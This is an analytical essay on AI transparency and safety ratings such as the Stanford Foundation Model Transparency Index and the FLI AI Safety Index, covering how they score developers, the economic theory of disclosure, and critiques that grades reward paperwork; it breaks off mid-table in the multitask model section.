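# Do transparency grades and labels make AI developers more open about safety?

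## What the grades are and how they are produced

A graded disclosure label is a public score, letter, tier or standard table that ranks an AI developer, or one of its models, by how much information about it is public. Some look like school reports or league tables, and a few are openly modeled on the energy labels on refrigerators and the nutrition labels on food. The rater is the body that sets the criteria and gives the grade. An indicator is a single criterion, usually a yes-or-no question about whether some piece of information is public.

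The labels are only a few years old. In July 2023, two researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands published an online table tracking how open ChatGPT's rivals were, covering those that called themselves open. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) describe their table as the first global openness index for models of that kind. That same October in 2023, a Stanford-led group of academics scored ten companies on transparency. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition of its AI report card in July 2026.

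Many raters hope their grades will change developers' practices. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that measuring companies matters partly for "encouraging developers to adopt more transparent practices". Whether grades have that effect depends on the outcome considered. A developer may get a higher score, disclose more, or behave more safely, and any one of these can happen without the other two.

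The grades mostly cover foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad collections of text, images or other data and used in many products. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on foundation models. Training sets the values of a model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, even if the developer withholds the training data, the code and the test results. A developer that keeps the weights private usually sells access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers.

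Much of the evidence comes from two kinds of document. Developers publish a model card or system card with a model, describing its abilities, tests and limits. A safety framework covers the whole company and sets out which risks the developer tests for, such as help with biological weapons, and what the developer will do when a model reaches a threshold. Safety transparency means public information about a model's risks, how the developer tested them, what it did about them and who decides on release.

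### Disclosure and practice, ratings and certificates

A disclosure grade records what a developer has told the public, which may be a poor guide to what the developer does. For example, a developer that trains its model on rented computers may not know how much electricity the training used. In the 2025 Stanford index, Wan and colleagues generally still award the point for disclosing this if the developer says it lacks the figure and names the cloud company that has it, even though the figure stays private.

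A company might also protect its model weights very well but publish nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on this kind of security out of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) because companies rarely disclose it, and acknowledges that it is hard for outsiders to tell poor transparency from poor safety work.

A rating also differs from a certificate. A certificate shows that somebody has checked that a product meets a minimum standard, while a rating places the product on a scale, however low it scores. The German specification VDE SPEC 90012, which grades AI products from A to G, sets no minimum. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, leave it to companies, users or governments to decide which grade they will accept. Casadomo (2024), a Spanish trade publication, drew the same contrast when it reported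 on a later joint specification from the engineering bodies IEEE and VDE and the French initiative Positive AI, which replaces the usual pass or fail with graded results on six principles. The AI schemes below are ratings in this sense, so an F from the Future of Life Institute does not prevent a developer from selling a model.

Before publishing a grade, every rater must decide what to ask, where to look for answers, who judges them, and how to combine them. The last decision matters more than it may seem. AIAL, a research group on AI accountability, notes in its work on documentation quality that individual questions can be combined into one score or label in various ways. Raters of AI developers have chosen quite different methods.

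### Counting disclosures: the Stanford index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Stanford index) scores each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator the company satisfies. An indicator about water use therefore adds as much to the score as one about dangerous capabilities.

The 2025 indicators fall into three domains that follow a model from its raw materials to its users:

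- **Upstream (34 indicators)** covers what went into the model. What are the five largest sources of licensed data? How much computation did the final training run take?
- **Model (30 indicators)** covers the model and its release. Which risks did the developer consider? Did outside parties test the model before release? At what thresholds does a risk become unacceptable?
- **Downstream (36 indicators)** covers use and its consequences. Which enterprises use the model most? Does the developer report incidents of misuse? Does it publish a policy that protects whistleblowers?

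Only 25 of the 100 indicators concern safety, and they cover risks, mitigations, monitoring after release and accountability. Another 20 cover training data, and nine cover computing. A company can therefore move a long way up or down the table without saying anything new about safety.

The team has gathered evidence differently for each edition. In 2023 it searched for public information itself and let companies dispute the result. In 2024 it asked companies to write reports that addressed every indicator, and they could use these reports to publish information they had never made public. The 2025 edition combined the two methods. The team approached 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports. They had four weeks and could ask for two more. The team then used websites, model cards, research papers and regulatory filings to prepare reports on six other companies that it thought too important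 to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

An AI agent searched for information on those six companies in parallel with the human searchers. On average, it found relevant material that they had overlooked on 13 indicators per company and missed material that they had found on eight. It was best at finding information scattered across many web pages, and weaker at finding answers deep in a single technical document. Because it also returned passages that only looked relevant, team members reviewed everything it found.

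Two members of the team then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. The team sent draft scores to every company, including those that had declined to write a report, and gave them a week to respond initially. Long email exchanges and video meetings often followed. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points, and the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, rose by 19. The team changed a few scores to apply its criteria evenly, but the great majority of changes were in response to what companies sent.

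The average final score was just under 41, and nearly a quarter of that was added after the first draft. The index therefore partly measures whether a company has someone with the time and permission to reply.

The scorers decide whether a disclosure is public and specific enough to satisfy the indicator. The published method has no step for checking whether it is true. The 2025 edition tightened what counts as specific. A company could previously earn a point for saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities that it deliberately improved in the later stages of training. A claim that outsiders can reproduce a test now requires published code and prompts. Nine indicators carried over unchanged, 36 were reworked and 55 are new, so a score of 50 in 2025 is not equivalent to a score of 50 in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency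 Index* (2025), the project's own summary, includes a more general warning about comparing the two years.

### Grading by panel: the FLI index

Unlike the Stanford index, which is based on counting, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (FLI index) relies on expert judgment. The summer 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10).

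The index grades both practice and disclosure. The domain on current harms uses results from safety benchmarks, which are standard tests that outside groups run on the models, and records of incidents and military use. The domain on information sharing covers whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions its chatbot receives before a user types anything, and whether it reports serious incidents to governments. Some indicators in the same domain record a company's stance, including whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement against building superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that this is safe. Another records whether the company completed the institute's own survey.

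That survey has 35 questions on matters that public documents tend to leave vague: whistleblowing policies, outside testing, and how companies manage models that they use only internally. The 2026 version also covers each outside tester's financial and governance ties to the company. The institute sent it out in April 2026, and five of the nine companies answered. Staff combined the answers with system cards, research papers, policy documents, testimony and press reports up to June 3. For the domain on safety frameworks, they used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates such frameworks, but the institute's reviewers did the scoring.

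All this went into a set of grading sheets for seven reviewers, a panel of machine-learning professors and specialists in governance that included Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The steps from there to a letter are these:

1. Each reviewer takes the domains that match his or her expertise, reads the evidence, and gives every company a letter for the domain. The sheets describe what each grade requires in absolute terms, so that in principle all nine companies could get an A, or an F.
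2. Within a domain the reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. The institute sets no fixed weights.
3. The institute converts letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades for each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores and turns the result back into a letter.

The published figures suggest that the final conversion to a letter grade rounds down, since OpenAI's average of 2.28 became a C although a C+ is 2.3. Each domain makes up a sixth of the overall grade, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weights the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety counts for about 4% of the total, and each of the ten on information sharing counts for less than 2%.

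Expert reviewers can recognize when a safety framework is long but has little substance, which would be hard to detect with a yes-or-no question. However, the institute publishes only the evidence and the average grades and keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C came from general agreement or from a panel split evenly between As and Fs. The institute also says that it cannot independently check companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

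### Scoring openness

Openness indices usually grade models rather than companies, and they grew out of a dispute over the term "open source." The term used to mean that anyone could read, change and redistribute a program's code. Developers then began to describe models as open or open source when they had released little besides the weights, a practice critics call open-washing.

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) divide openness into 14 dimensions, grouped under availability, documentation, and access and licensing. They demonstrate the method on two models whose makers both called them open source. BloomZ's makers released the source code for training, fine-tuning and running it, along with detailed papers on its training data. For Llama 2, Meta shared only scripts for running the model, and described the data as "a new mix of data from publicly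 available sources". The weights of both models were available, but users had to fill in a form to get Llama 2's.

Each dimension is marked open (1 point), partial (0.5) or closed (0), and all dimensions carry equal weight. A model with five open marks, four partial and five closed would score 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 out of 14. The two researchers also show how to divide the range of scores into equal bands, giving classes like those of the EU energy label, but they point out that each such simplification loses information. For image generators they adjust the list of dimensions, and the adjusted list covers safety indirectly. A developer earns an open mark if it filters users' requests and documents the filter, and loses credit if it does not reveal whether it watermarks its images.

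Their framework now runs as the European Open Source AI Index, a public resource at Radboud University that a small team maintains with help from volunteers. The list of features has changed over time. The website's description still gives the number as 14, the launch announcement gave it as 15, and the site's filter offered 12 in August 2026. The index still shows the evidence for its marks. In its entry for *OLMo*, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, every feature has a short note and a link to the relevant dataset, code or paper. Anybody can follow the link and contest the mark. The rule on training data is fairly lenient, since a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method or the full dataset is each enough to satisfy it.

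Artificial Analysis, a company that sells and publishes comparisons of AI models, launched a rival scale in December 2025. According to its *Openness Index Methodology*, assessors use only public information that comes from the developer itself. They mark a model's weights, training data and training method from 0 to 3 for access and from 0 to 3 for licence terms. For training data, they separately mark the huge general collection a model learns from first (pre-training) and the smaller sets that then teach it to follow instructions or to reason (post-training), and average the two. Each of the three areas is worth up to 6 points, and the company converts the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100.

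Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Specification V1.0* uses the Allen Institute's OLMo 3 as an example for many of its levels.

| Component | Access or disclosure | Licence | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 (anyone can download them) | 3 (no meaningful limits) | 6 |
| Pre-training data | 3 (full data shared) | 1 (commercial use, with attribution) | 4 |
| Post-training data | 3 (full data shared) | 1 (commercial use, with attribution) | 4 |
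| Data, average of the two stages | | | 4 |
| Method | 3 (full technical details) | 3 (full training code, commercial use allowed) | 6 |

The model earns 6 + 4 + 6 = 16 points out of 18, for a score of 89. It loses two points because users of the data must credit its source. No model on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores higher. At the low end, OpenAI's o3 scored 6, or one point out of 18. The index gives one point to a closed model whose API shows customers only part of the text it generates.

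Nothing in that table concerns risk, so a developer could publish its weights, data and code and score 100 without having run any safety tests. Artificial Analysis (2025) says that the index presumes no optimal level of openness, and that both safety and competition can be reasons to withhold information.

A third openness scheme, the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Tool, is a questionnaire that developers fill in themselves. According to LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI branch, developers enter which parts of a model are available and under what licences, and the tool assigns a class such as Open Model, Open Tooling or Open Science.

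### Labels modelled on packaging

Nutrition-style labels for AI descend from the model card, a short standard document to accompany a trained model, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The developer writes the card, which carries no grade and needs no outside approval. Model cards do not consistently give the same facts in the same order, as a label would to let readers compare products. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They counted 947 different section titles, and information on how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. Safety evaluation appeared in about 65% of the 100 cards, often superficially.

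Others modelled their labels more literally on food packaging. The Data Nutrition Project, begun in 2018, designed a label for datasets that lists their contents and suitable uses. Twilio, a communications-software company, attaches "AI Nutrition Facts" panels to its own AI features, with rows for the underlying model and the use of customer data, and fills in the panels itself. Free Systems' *Model Cards* (2026) was produced from outside the developers. The project read the model cards of 28 recent models and turned them into a deck of trading cards that lets users compare the safety evidence and spot the gaps in it.

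The AI Energy Score is modelled on the energy stickers on appliances and, like them, gives one to five stars. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) presented ratings for 166 models on ten tasks, such as generating text or images. Unlike nearly everything else in this family, the score is based on measurement. The project runs open models itself, and developers of closed ones can have them tested in a sealed software environment that protects the model. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* adds that all tests use the same type of Nvidia chip and count only that chip's energy use. Five stars go to the models that use the least energy among those tested on the same task, so a model's rating depends on its rivals. The raters and the rated also overlap, since Salesforce, which helped to create the score, announced that it would be the first developer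 to publish results for its own proprietary models.

Germany's VDE, an association of electrical engineers that also writes standards, took "the well-known energy efficiency labels for household appliances" as a model, according to its project leader, Sebastian Hallensleben (VDE, 2022). The resulting VDE SPEC 90012 grades a product on five values that are much harder to measure than energy use: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. A letter for "fairness" means nothing by itself, so the specification breaks each value into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observable states with a level attached. For example, one indicator under transparency is whether the developer has documented where its data came from. A developer gets an A for structured datasheets with full details on who collected the data, how, and what happened to it afterwards,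 and a G for no documentation. The indicator results are combined into results for each criterion, and then for each value, so that a buyer could see one product do well on privacy and another on transparency.

Hauschke and Hildebrandt drew on a working group with members from Siemens, BASF, SAP, the testing company TÜV Süd and several universities. Bosch was one of the initiators, so firms that might one day carry the label helped to write it. Many of the questions concern internal processes that only a product's maker can describe. To check the answers, VDE now advertises independent evaluation by a body called AIQ alongside the specification, which moves the scheme some way towards certification.

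### Scoring by machine

All the methods described so far that involve reading documents are slow. The 2025 Stanford index took its team a year. Mamirov and colleagues used AI models to do the reading instead. For each item on their list, their program searches the public web, and three language models independently label the item as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, with the final label decided by majority. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3.

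They also weight the items, which the Stanford team does not. Safety evaluation makes up 25% of the score and critical risks, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, another 20%, while hardware, software and energy use together make up 5%. xAI, the developer of Grok, scored around 80% on this scale, among the best of all providers, in the same season that it tied for last place in the Stanford index with 14 points out of 100. The two exercises examined different sets of documents, and the Stanford team graded an older Grok. Even so, a gap that large suggests that a grade depends heavily on the rater's choice of questions and weights. The automated method tests how complete the documentation is but cannot test whether it is accurate.

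| Rater and scheme | Object graded | Source of evidence | Verification | Form of grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, Stanford index | Company, through its flagship model | Company reports, or the team's own search | Two scorers check each disclosure against the criterion; no test of truth | Score out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute, FLI index | Company | Public documents, press reports, outside benchmarks, company survey | Seven reviewers judge the evidence; company claims taken as true | Letter, A+ to F |
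| European Open Source AI Index | Model | Public documents and files | Linked evidence that anyone can contest | Open, partial or closed on each feature; ranking |
| Artificial Analysis, Openness Index | Model | Developer's public information | Company's own assessors | Score out of 100 |
| LF AI & Data, Model Openness Tool | Model | Developer's answers | Self-service | Class |
| Hugging Face and partners, AI Energy Score | Model, on one task | Test runs | Direct measurement | One to five stars |
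| Hauschke and Hildebrandt, VDE SPEC 90012 | AI product | Maker's documents and processes | Independent evaluation on offer | Letter, A to G, for each of five values |
| Mamirov and colleagues, AI Transparency Atlas | Model | Automated web search | Majority vote of three AI models | Percentage |

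## The view that public grades pull developers upward

The Stanford team listed "push for change" among the aims of its index in its launch post, *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?* (2023). Rishi Bommasani, who set up the project with Percy Liang, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that companies could now see how they compared with their competitors, which "we hope will motivate them to improve their transparency". Meta came first that year with 54 points out of 100, but Bommasani did not want the others to treat Meta as the goal and said they should be "trying to get to 80, 90, or possibly 100".

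The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 edition lists changes by which each of the nine developers could raise its "future scores with relatively modest effort". Some only require writing and publishing a document, such as the full safety framework that the institute wants from DeepSeek and Mistral. Others concern who holds power in a company or what the company does. The institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI to build a substantial safety team, which would take more than modest effort. The institute therefore hopes for safer practice as well as more disclosure. The Stanford team also wants more responsible conduct, but regards disclosure as a first step that allows regulators and lawmakers to decide what needs to change.

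The political scientists Judith Kelley of Duke University and Beth Simmons of Harvard have developed the general argument by studying ratings of countries on matters such as corruption and press freedom. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons 2015) argues that publishing a rating is a way of exercising power, even if the rater can neither pay nor punish anyone. Their *Introduction* (2019) to a later set of studies puts most weight on repetition, because a new ranking every year or two keeps governments thinking about how they look beside their neighbors. Their *Governance by Other Means* argues that such rankings can provoke competition and so shape what states do without legislation.

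This works only if those being rated respect the rater. Kelley and Simmons point out that an index of national competitiveness carries different weight depending on whether the Swiss or the Russians compile it. Applying the same criteria to everyone at regular intervals also helps, because low scorers then find it harder to complain that they were singled out. Raters of AI developers meet these conditions fairly well. They publish new editions, compare rivals in one table and draw on well-known academics, and newspapers report the results.

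### Why silence should unravel

Economists have a more exact reason to expect disclosure to spread. Their theory predicts that silent sellers will begin to disclose one after another, starting with those whose quality is highest, and they call this the unravelling result. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of the field, describe it as the best-known theory of quality disclosure and credit it to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

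Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot lie, either because a demonstration would expose the lie or because the law forbids false advertising. If communication costs nothing and the customer can tell when the salesman has withheld something, the customer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything missing is very unfavorable. The salesman can then do no better than reveal everything.

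Suppose, for example, that the quality of developers' safety testing is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it for free. Customers prefer better testing, and they know the range but not any particular developer's figure. They therefore assume each silent developer's figure is the average for all the silent ones. At first no developer has disclosed its figure, so that average is 50.

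| Step | Quality of the silent developers | Customers' estimate for each | Developers that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those from 25 to 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those from 12.5 to 25 |
| 4 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | Those from 6.25 to 12.5 |
| 5 | 0 to 6.25 | 3.125 | Those from 3.125 to 6.25 |

A developer whose testing rates 30 stays silent at step 1 because customers then assume it rates 50. Once every developer above 50 has disclosed, customers assume the silent ones rate 25, so silence now puts this developer five points below its actual rating. Its testing has not changed, but customers' estimate has fallen because the higher-rated developers are no longer silent.

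Each step halves the silent group, so after seven steps fewer than one developer in a hundred is still silent. The process continues as long as developers below any level *t* above zero keep quiet. Customers would estimate the level of those developers at *t*/2, so one just below *t* would do better to disclose. The steps don't have to happen in sequence, since customers who have followed the reasoning to its end will assume the worst of a silent developer from the start (Milgrom's extreme skepticism).

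The result depends on some strong assumptions:

- Disclosures are truthful, or the audience can check them.
- Disclosing costs nothing, which many developers would dispute.
- The audience notices when a developer has said nothing.
- The audience draws the right inference from silence, namely that the hidden facts are probably bad.

Dranove and Jin add several more, including that sellers know their own quality and that quality has a single, well-defined dimension.

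A public index could help most by showing what developers leave out. Few customers would think to ask whether a developer let outsiders test a model before release, so few would notice if it never mentioned the subject. The Stanford index publishes the zeros that developers get for undisclosed items, and its single total is closer to the one dimension that the theory requires.

However, an index cannot make readers draw the right inference. Dranove and Jin report that restaurants usually did not show customers their hygiene reports until regulation required it, and suggest that patients may keep believing their hospital is above average even when it discloses nothing. Customers of AI developers could be just as trusting.

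Some developers may also be silent because they never ran the test and have no results to hide. In most markets, that possibility would weaken the case for being skeptical of silence, because outsiders couldn't tell whether a silent company was hiding bad results or had none to report. It matters less for safety testing, where failing to run a test is also a reason for concern.

Unlike the quality figure in the example, the Stanford score measures only disclosure. Stanford CRFM explained when it launched the index that a company that reported paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for disclosing wages. The company would have a reason to raise those wages only if someone read the answer and reacted to it.

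### Four routes that need few readers

Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot by consulting a transparency index, but supporters of grades argue that a grade can still work through a few people who matter to the developer. The Stanford researchers and Kelley and Simmons between them describe four ways this could happen.

A low grade can embarrass the people whose work is graded, even if no customer leaves. Kelley and Simmons call this peer shaming. A minister or department that is graded poorly may change policy before the next round to protect their professional reputation, even if the rater has no material power. A head of safety or policy at an AI company could feel the same pressure if their counterparts at rival firms all read the same table of grades.

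Wan and colleagues think the 2025 scores reflect this fear of coming last. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, clustered in the middle of the table. The researchers infer that large companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little reason to stand out at the top. They are guessing at motives from five scores, and the five companies may simply have similar legal advice and similar information to protect. If the guess is right, fear of coming last raises the worst performers to the middle of the table but no further, well short of the 80 or 90 that Bommasani hoped for.

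Stanford CRFM expected certain employees, especially those on ethics and safety teams, to have an outsized influence inside their companies. It believed companies were silent on some subjects because nobody had considered whether to speak, not because they had weighed disclosure against profit or safety and decided against it. A list of 100 indicators prompts someone at the company to consider the question. The list also includes a written justification for each indicator and, for 82 of the 100 in 2023, an example of at least one developer that already satisfied it. An employee who wants to publish more can show a manager that a competitor has done so and come to no harm.

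Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) make the same point in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, writing that the index "empowers employees" to push for openness and gives companies "concrete targets". Kelley and Simmons describe a similar effect in government, where outside monitoring leads officials to search records, assign staff to collect data and study the rater's advice on improving.

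This view seems to me the most believable of the four, but only for information that companies are not determined to protect. In 2023 no company earned a point on Stanford's checklist for disclosing the copyright status of its training data, and several were facing lawsuits over that subject. Their lawyers are unlikely to allow such a disclosure during a lawsuit for the sake of a better grade.

A standard list of questions removes some of the work of deciding what to report and of finding, checking and writing up the information. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) turned the Stanford group's indicators into a reporting format and included a sample report. For each indicator that at least one developer had satisfied, the sample used an answer that showed good practice, drawing on nine developers in all. A company new to reporting could therefore use the sample answers as models,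 as well as the list of questions. The first index also offered a point for putting all the information in one place.

According to Wan and colleagues, companies set up internal processes for writing their 2024 reports. These processes save the most work if the questions stay the same, because a company can then update last year's answers. Companies had to redo much of that work after the indicators were overhauled in 2025.

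**Lawmakers can copy the criteria.** Bommasani told Stanford HAI that researchers can enable "other actors with greater teeth" to act. A legislator who wants to require transparency has to define it, and an index offers 100 definitions with notes on the difficult cases. For example, the European Parliament's draft of the EU's AI Act would have required developers to summarize the copyrighted material in their training data. Stanford CRFM thought this requirement too vague and proposed its own wording. It also noted that the draft didn't adequately cover the labor that goes into training data.

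A law could reach developers that don't care about their rank. It could also help developers that want to disclose more but are afraid to go first, since a company that publishes its model's risks may alarm investors while its rivals stay silent. Stanford CRFM argues that a rule binding all developers removes much of that disadvantage.

Wan and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act and a transparency bill in the US Congress incorporated the 2023 index. This is the raters' own account of their influence. The European Parliament's position on the Act, adopted in June 2023, four months before the index appeared, already required disclosure of some of the same things. The index therefore cannot have been the source of those requirements, though it may have helped refine the later text.

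### Why a letter might work better than a spreadsheet

Much of the case for giving a score, letter or tier, rather than publishing all the evidence and letting readers judge, is that it saves readers effort. Kelley and Simmons observe that a reader can scan a column of numbers in seconds, while the reports behind it could take weeks to read. Numbers also make it easy to compare a country with others or with itself a year earlier, and to calculate an average that people come to treat as the norm.

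They make a stronger claim about blacklists and watch lists, which draw a "bright line" between acceptable and unacceptable performance. Bad news of this kind attracts particular attention. Their main evidence comes from the annual US report on human trafficking, where they found that countries on the watch list were more likely to make trafficking a crime.

The theory of coarse grading adds that broad tiers can give developers more reason to improve than exact scores do, even though they tell the public less. Suppose one developer would score 50 without effort and 65 with it, while its only rival scores 80 either way. If the rater publishes exact scores and people look only at who came first, the weaker developer finishes second whatever it does and has no reason to try. If the rater instead publishes two tiers divided at 60, the weaker developer can join its rival in the upper tier by making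 the effort.

The effect of a pass-or-fail label depends heavily on where the passing score is set. If it is 60, the label gives a developer with 80 points no reason to reach 90, and it gives a developer that could reach only 40 no reason to try. Having several tiers reduces both problems, which is an argument for grades from A to F over pass or fail.

Coarse grades can also benefit the rater while harming the public. Dranove and Jin review models in which certifiers make their grades less precise to make more money from low-quality sellers. That motive disappears if the rater doesn't charge developers, but it could return if grading became a business.

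The Stanford index scores each indicator as pass or fail, so a company knows exactly which missing fact would earn another point. Stanford CRFM acknowledged the drawback that a developer just over the threshold gets the same point as one that discloses far more. The FLI index's letter grades are easy to understand, but the index has no fixed weights, so a developer cannot be sure what would raise a C to a B.

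### What this view predicts

If grades make developers more open, average scores should rise from one edition to the next. The rise should come from companies publishing information they had previously kept private, not from raters searching harder or marking more generously.

The lowest-scoring developers should improve the most. They have the most to fear from the ranking and the most examples to copy, and under the unravelling argument they are the last to disclose. However, their scores could rise even if the grades had no effect. A company that scored badly partly because the index's graders overlooked some of its documents will probably do better next time, even if nobody there has read the index.

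If public grades pull developers upward, graded developers should also improve more than similar ungraded ones. Bommasani and colleagues took inspiration from two audits of facial recognition software. The first found that systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, researchers tested the three companies' systems again and found much smaller gaps. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, and found gaps about as large as those in the first audit. This contrast makes it harder to attribute the improvement to general progress in the technology. Such comparisons are valuable because, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, it is notoriously hard to establish why a company changes what it discloses.

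Finally, on this view, the gains should last. If a developer published its energy use one year and left it out the next, the omission would be visible, and skeptical readers would suspect that the figure had got worse. A fair test of this would compare developers over time on criteria that have not changed, but the 2025 Stanford index kept very few of its earlier criteria.

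## The view that grades reward paperwork

A developer can raise a disclosure grade without revealing much, by having its staff write documents that match the criteria. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, who work on open models, made this argument against the first Stanford index on October 26, 2023, the month it came out. They published their critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023), on the blog of the research group EleutherAI and in Lambert's newsletter. They defined transparency as "openness in good faith" and complained that Stanford's definition suited technology companies.

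The critics had a stake in the result. All four had worked on BloomZ, one of the ten models in the index, or belonged to institutions that had. BloomZ came from BigScience, a large open research collaboration. Stanford gave it 53 points out of 100, while the critics rescored it on the same indicators and got 87, which they later lowered to 85.

### A checklist for commercial products

Their main objection was that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers build a model once, describe it in papers and let others download it under a license. A company that sells access to a model runs a continuing service, with terms of use and accounts it can suspend. Many of Stanford's questions apply only to such a service, such as whether the developer explains why it suspended a user and hears appeals. EleutherAI counted more than ten questions that made no sense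 for BloomZ. By its count, BloomZ also lost at least seven points for lacking usage rules that the critics thought its license already contained.

OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48. It earned half the available points for training methods and basic facts about the model, although OpenAI had published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. The critics wrote that researchers would have given it zero. Releasing the weights and training data lets outsiders check a developer's other claims, but by the critics' count it was worth three points out of 100.

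They also accused the Stanford team of treating transparency as a goal when it is only a tool. People want information about a model so that they can check claims or hold somebody responsible, and they can't tell from a total score whether the information is useful for that. The critics cited Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. They expected a "pay-to-win game" in which large companies would hire people to write something for each of the 100 items, while small teams fell behind.

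The critics were especially scornful of giving developers points for writing about risk. A gun company, they argued, does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. This is a good objection to an indicator that a developer can satisfy by listing the risks it considered. It applies less well to test results, because anybody can look up firearm injuries, but only the developer may know how much its unreleased model helped testers who were trying to make a pathogen.

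Finally, the critics found plain mistakes. The Stanford team had marked the owner of the computers used to train BloomZ as undisclosed, although the BloomZ paper names the owner. The team also missed training data details linked from the model card.

### Stanford's answers

The Stanford team replied in correspondence, which EleutherAI quotes, and in its own papers. It largely agrees with its critics about the purpose of transparency. In *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) write that transparency is "not an end in itself" and that its main benefits come from the changes it prompts in business practice. They warn that the index could encourage disclosure for show, and that companies with more lawyers and documentation staff will probably score better. The critics had already objected that the team listed these risks and built the index anyway.

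The team replied that releasing a model's weights helps a developer earn six different points. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are private, had earned five of the six. They also corrected their own first version, which had overlooked the one point that does depend on releasing the weights.

Some of the complaints led to changes, or at least no longer apply:

| Complaint in 2023 | Position by the 2025 edition |
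|---|---|
| The team missed published documents | Mostly met. Companies can write their own reports or correct the team's |
| The questions do not suit research projects | Met by narrowing the index, which now covers only companies |
| A developer that rents computers may not know its energy use | Met. It can earn the point by saying so and naming the provider |
| Nobody can see how far scores moved during negotiations | Partly met. The team publishes the average change |
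| Releasing weights and data counts for little | Not met. Open weights are still worth one point, and outside access to the training data another |
| Developers must say how to detect the model's output, though no reliable method exists for text | Not met. The indicator is still there |
| A single total invites companies to chase points | Not met |

Lambert was one of three outside researchers whom Wan and colleagues thank for reviewing the 2025 indicators.

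The team kept requiring explicit statements. The critics thought it unreasonable to penalize researchers for not stating that they don't sell user data when they plainly have none to sell. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that the rule lets anyone rescore a developer and get the same result. Several companies asked the team to mark some indicators "Not Applicable", but the scoring allowed only yes or no.

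Later results count against the "pay-to-win" charge, at least if it means that a high score takes a large company's budget. The top scorer in 2024, with 85 points, was StarCoder, a model from another open research collaboration. In 2025 the top three were IBM and two much smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, all well ahead of Google, Amazon and Meta. A developer's willingness to do the paperwork seems to matter more than its budget. IBM, which scored 95, formatted almost every answer like the examples the Stanford team had supplied.

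### How rewarding one task can starve another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general account of this problem in their 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends more time preparing them for the test and less time encouraging things like curiosity, which the test doesn't measure.

A simplified version for AI developers has two tasks. Let *d* be effort spent on documentation and *s* effort spent on safety work. Each unit of documentation is worth *a* to the developer, partly because it raises the grade. Each unit of safety work is worth *b*, for reasons that have nothing to do with grades, such as avoiding accidents and lawsuits. The cost of doing both is

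½*d*² + ½*s*² + *kds*

where *k* (between −1 and 1) says how the tasks affect each other. If *k* is positive, they compete for the same people, so more of one makes the other more expensive. The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

*d* + *ks* = *a* and *s* + *kd* = *b*

Solving the two equations gives

*d* = (*a* − *kb*) / (1 − *k*²) and *s* = (*b* − *ka*) / (1 − *k*²)

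Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 6, and a new public grade raises *a* to 9. Safety work is still worth as much to the developer as before.

| Relation between the tasks | Documentation, before and after | Safety work, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (*k* = 0.5) | 4 → 8 | 4 → 2 |
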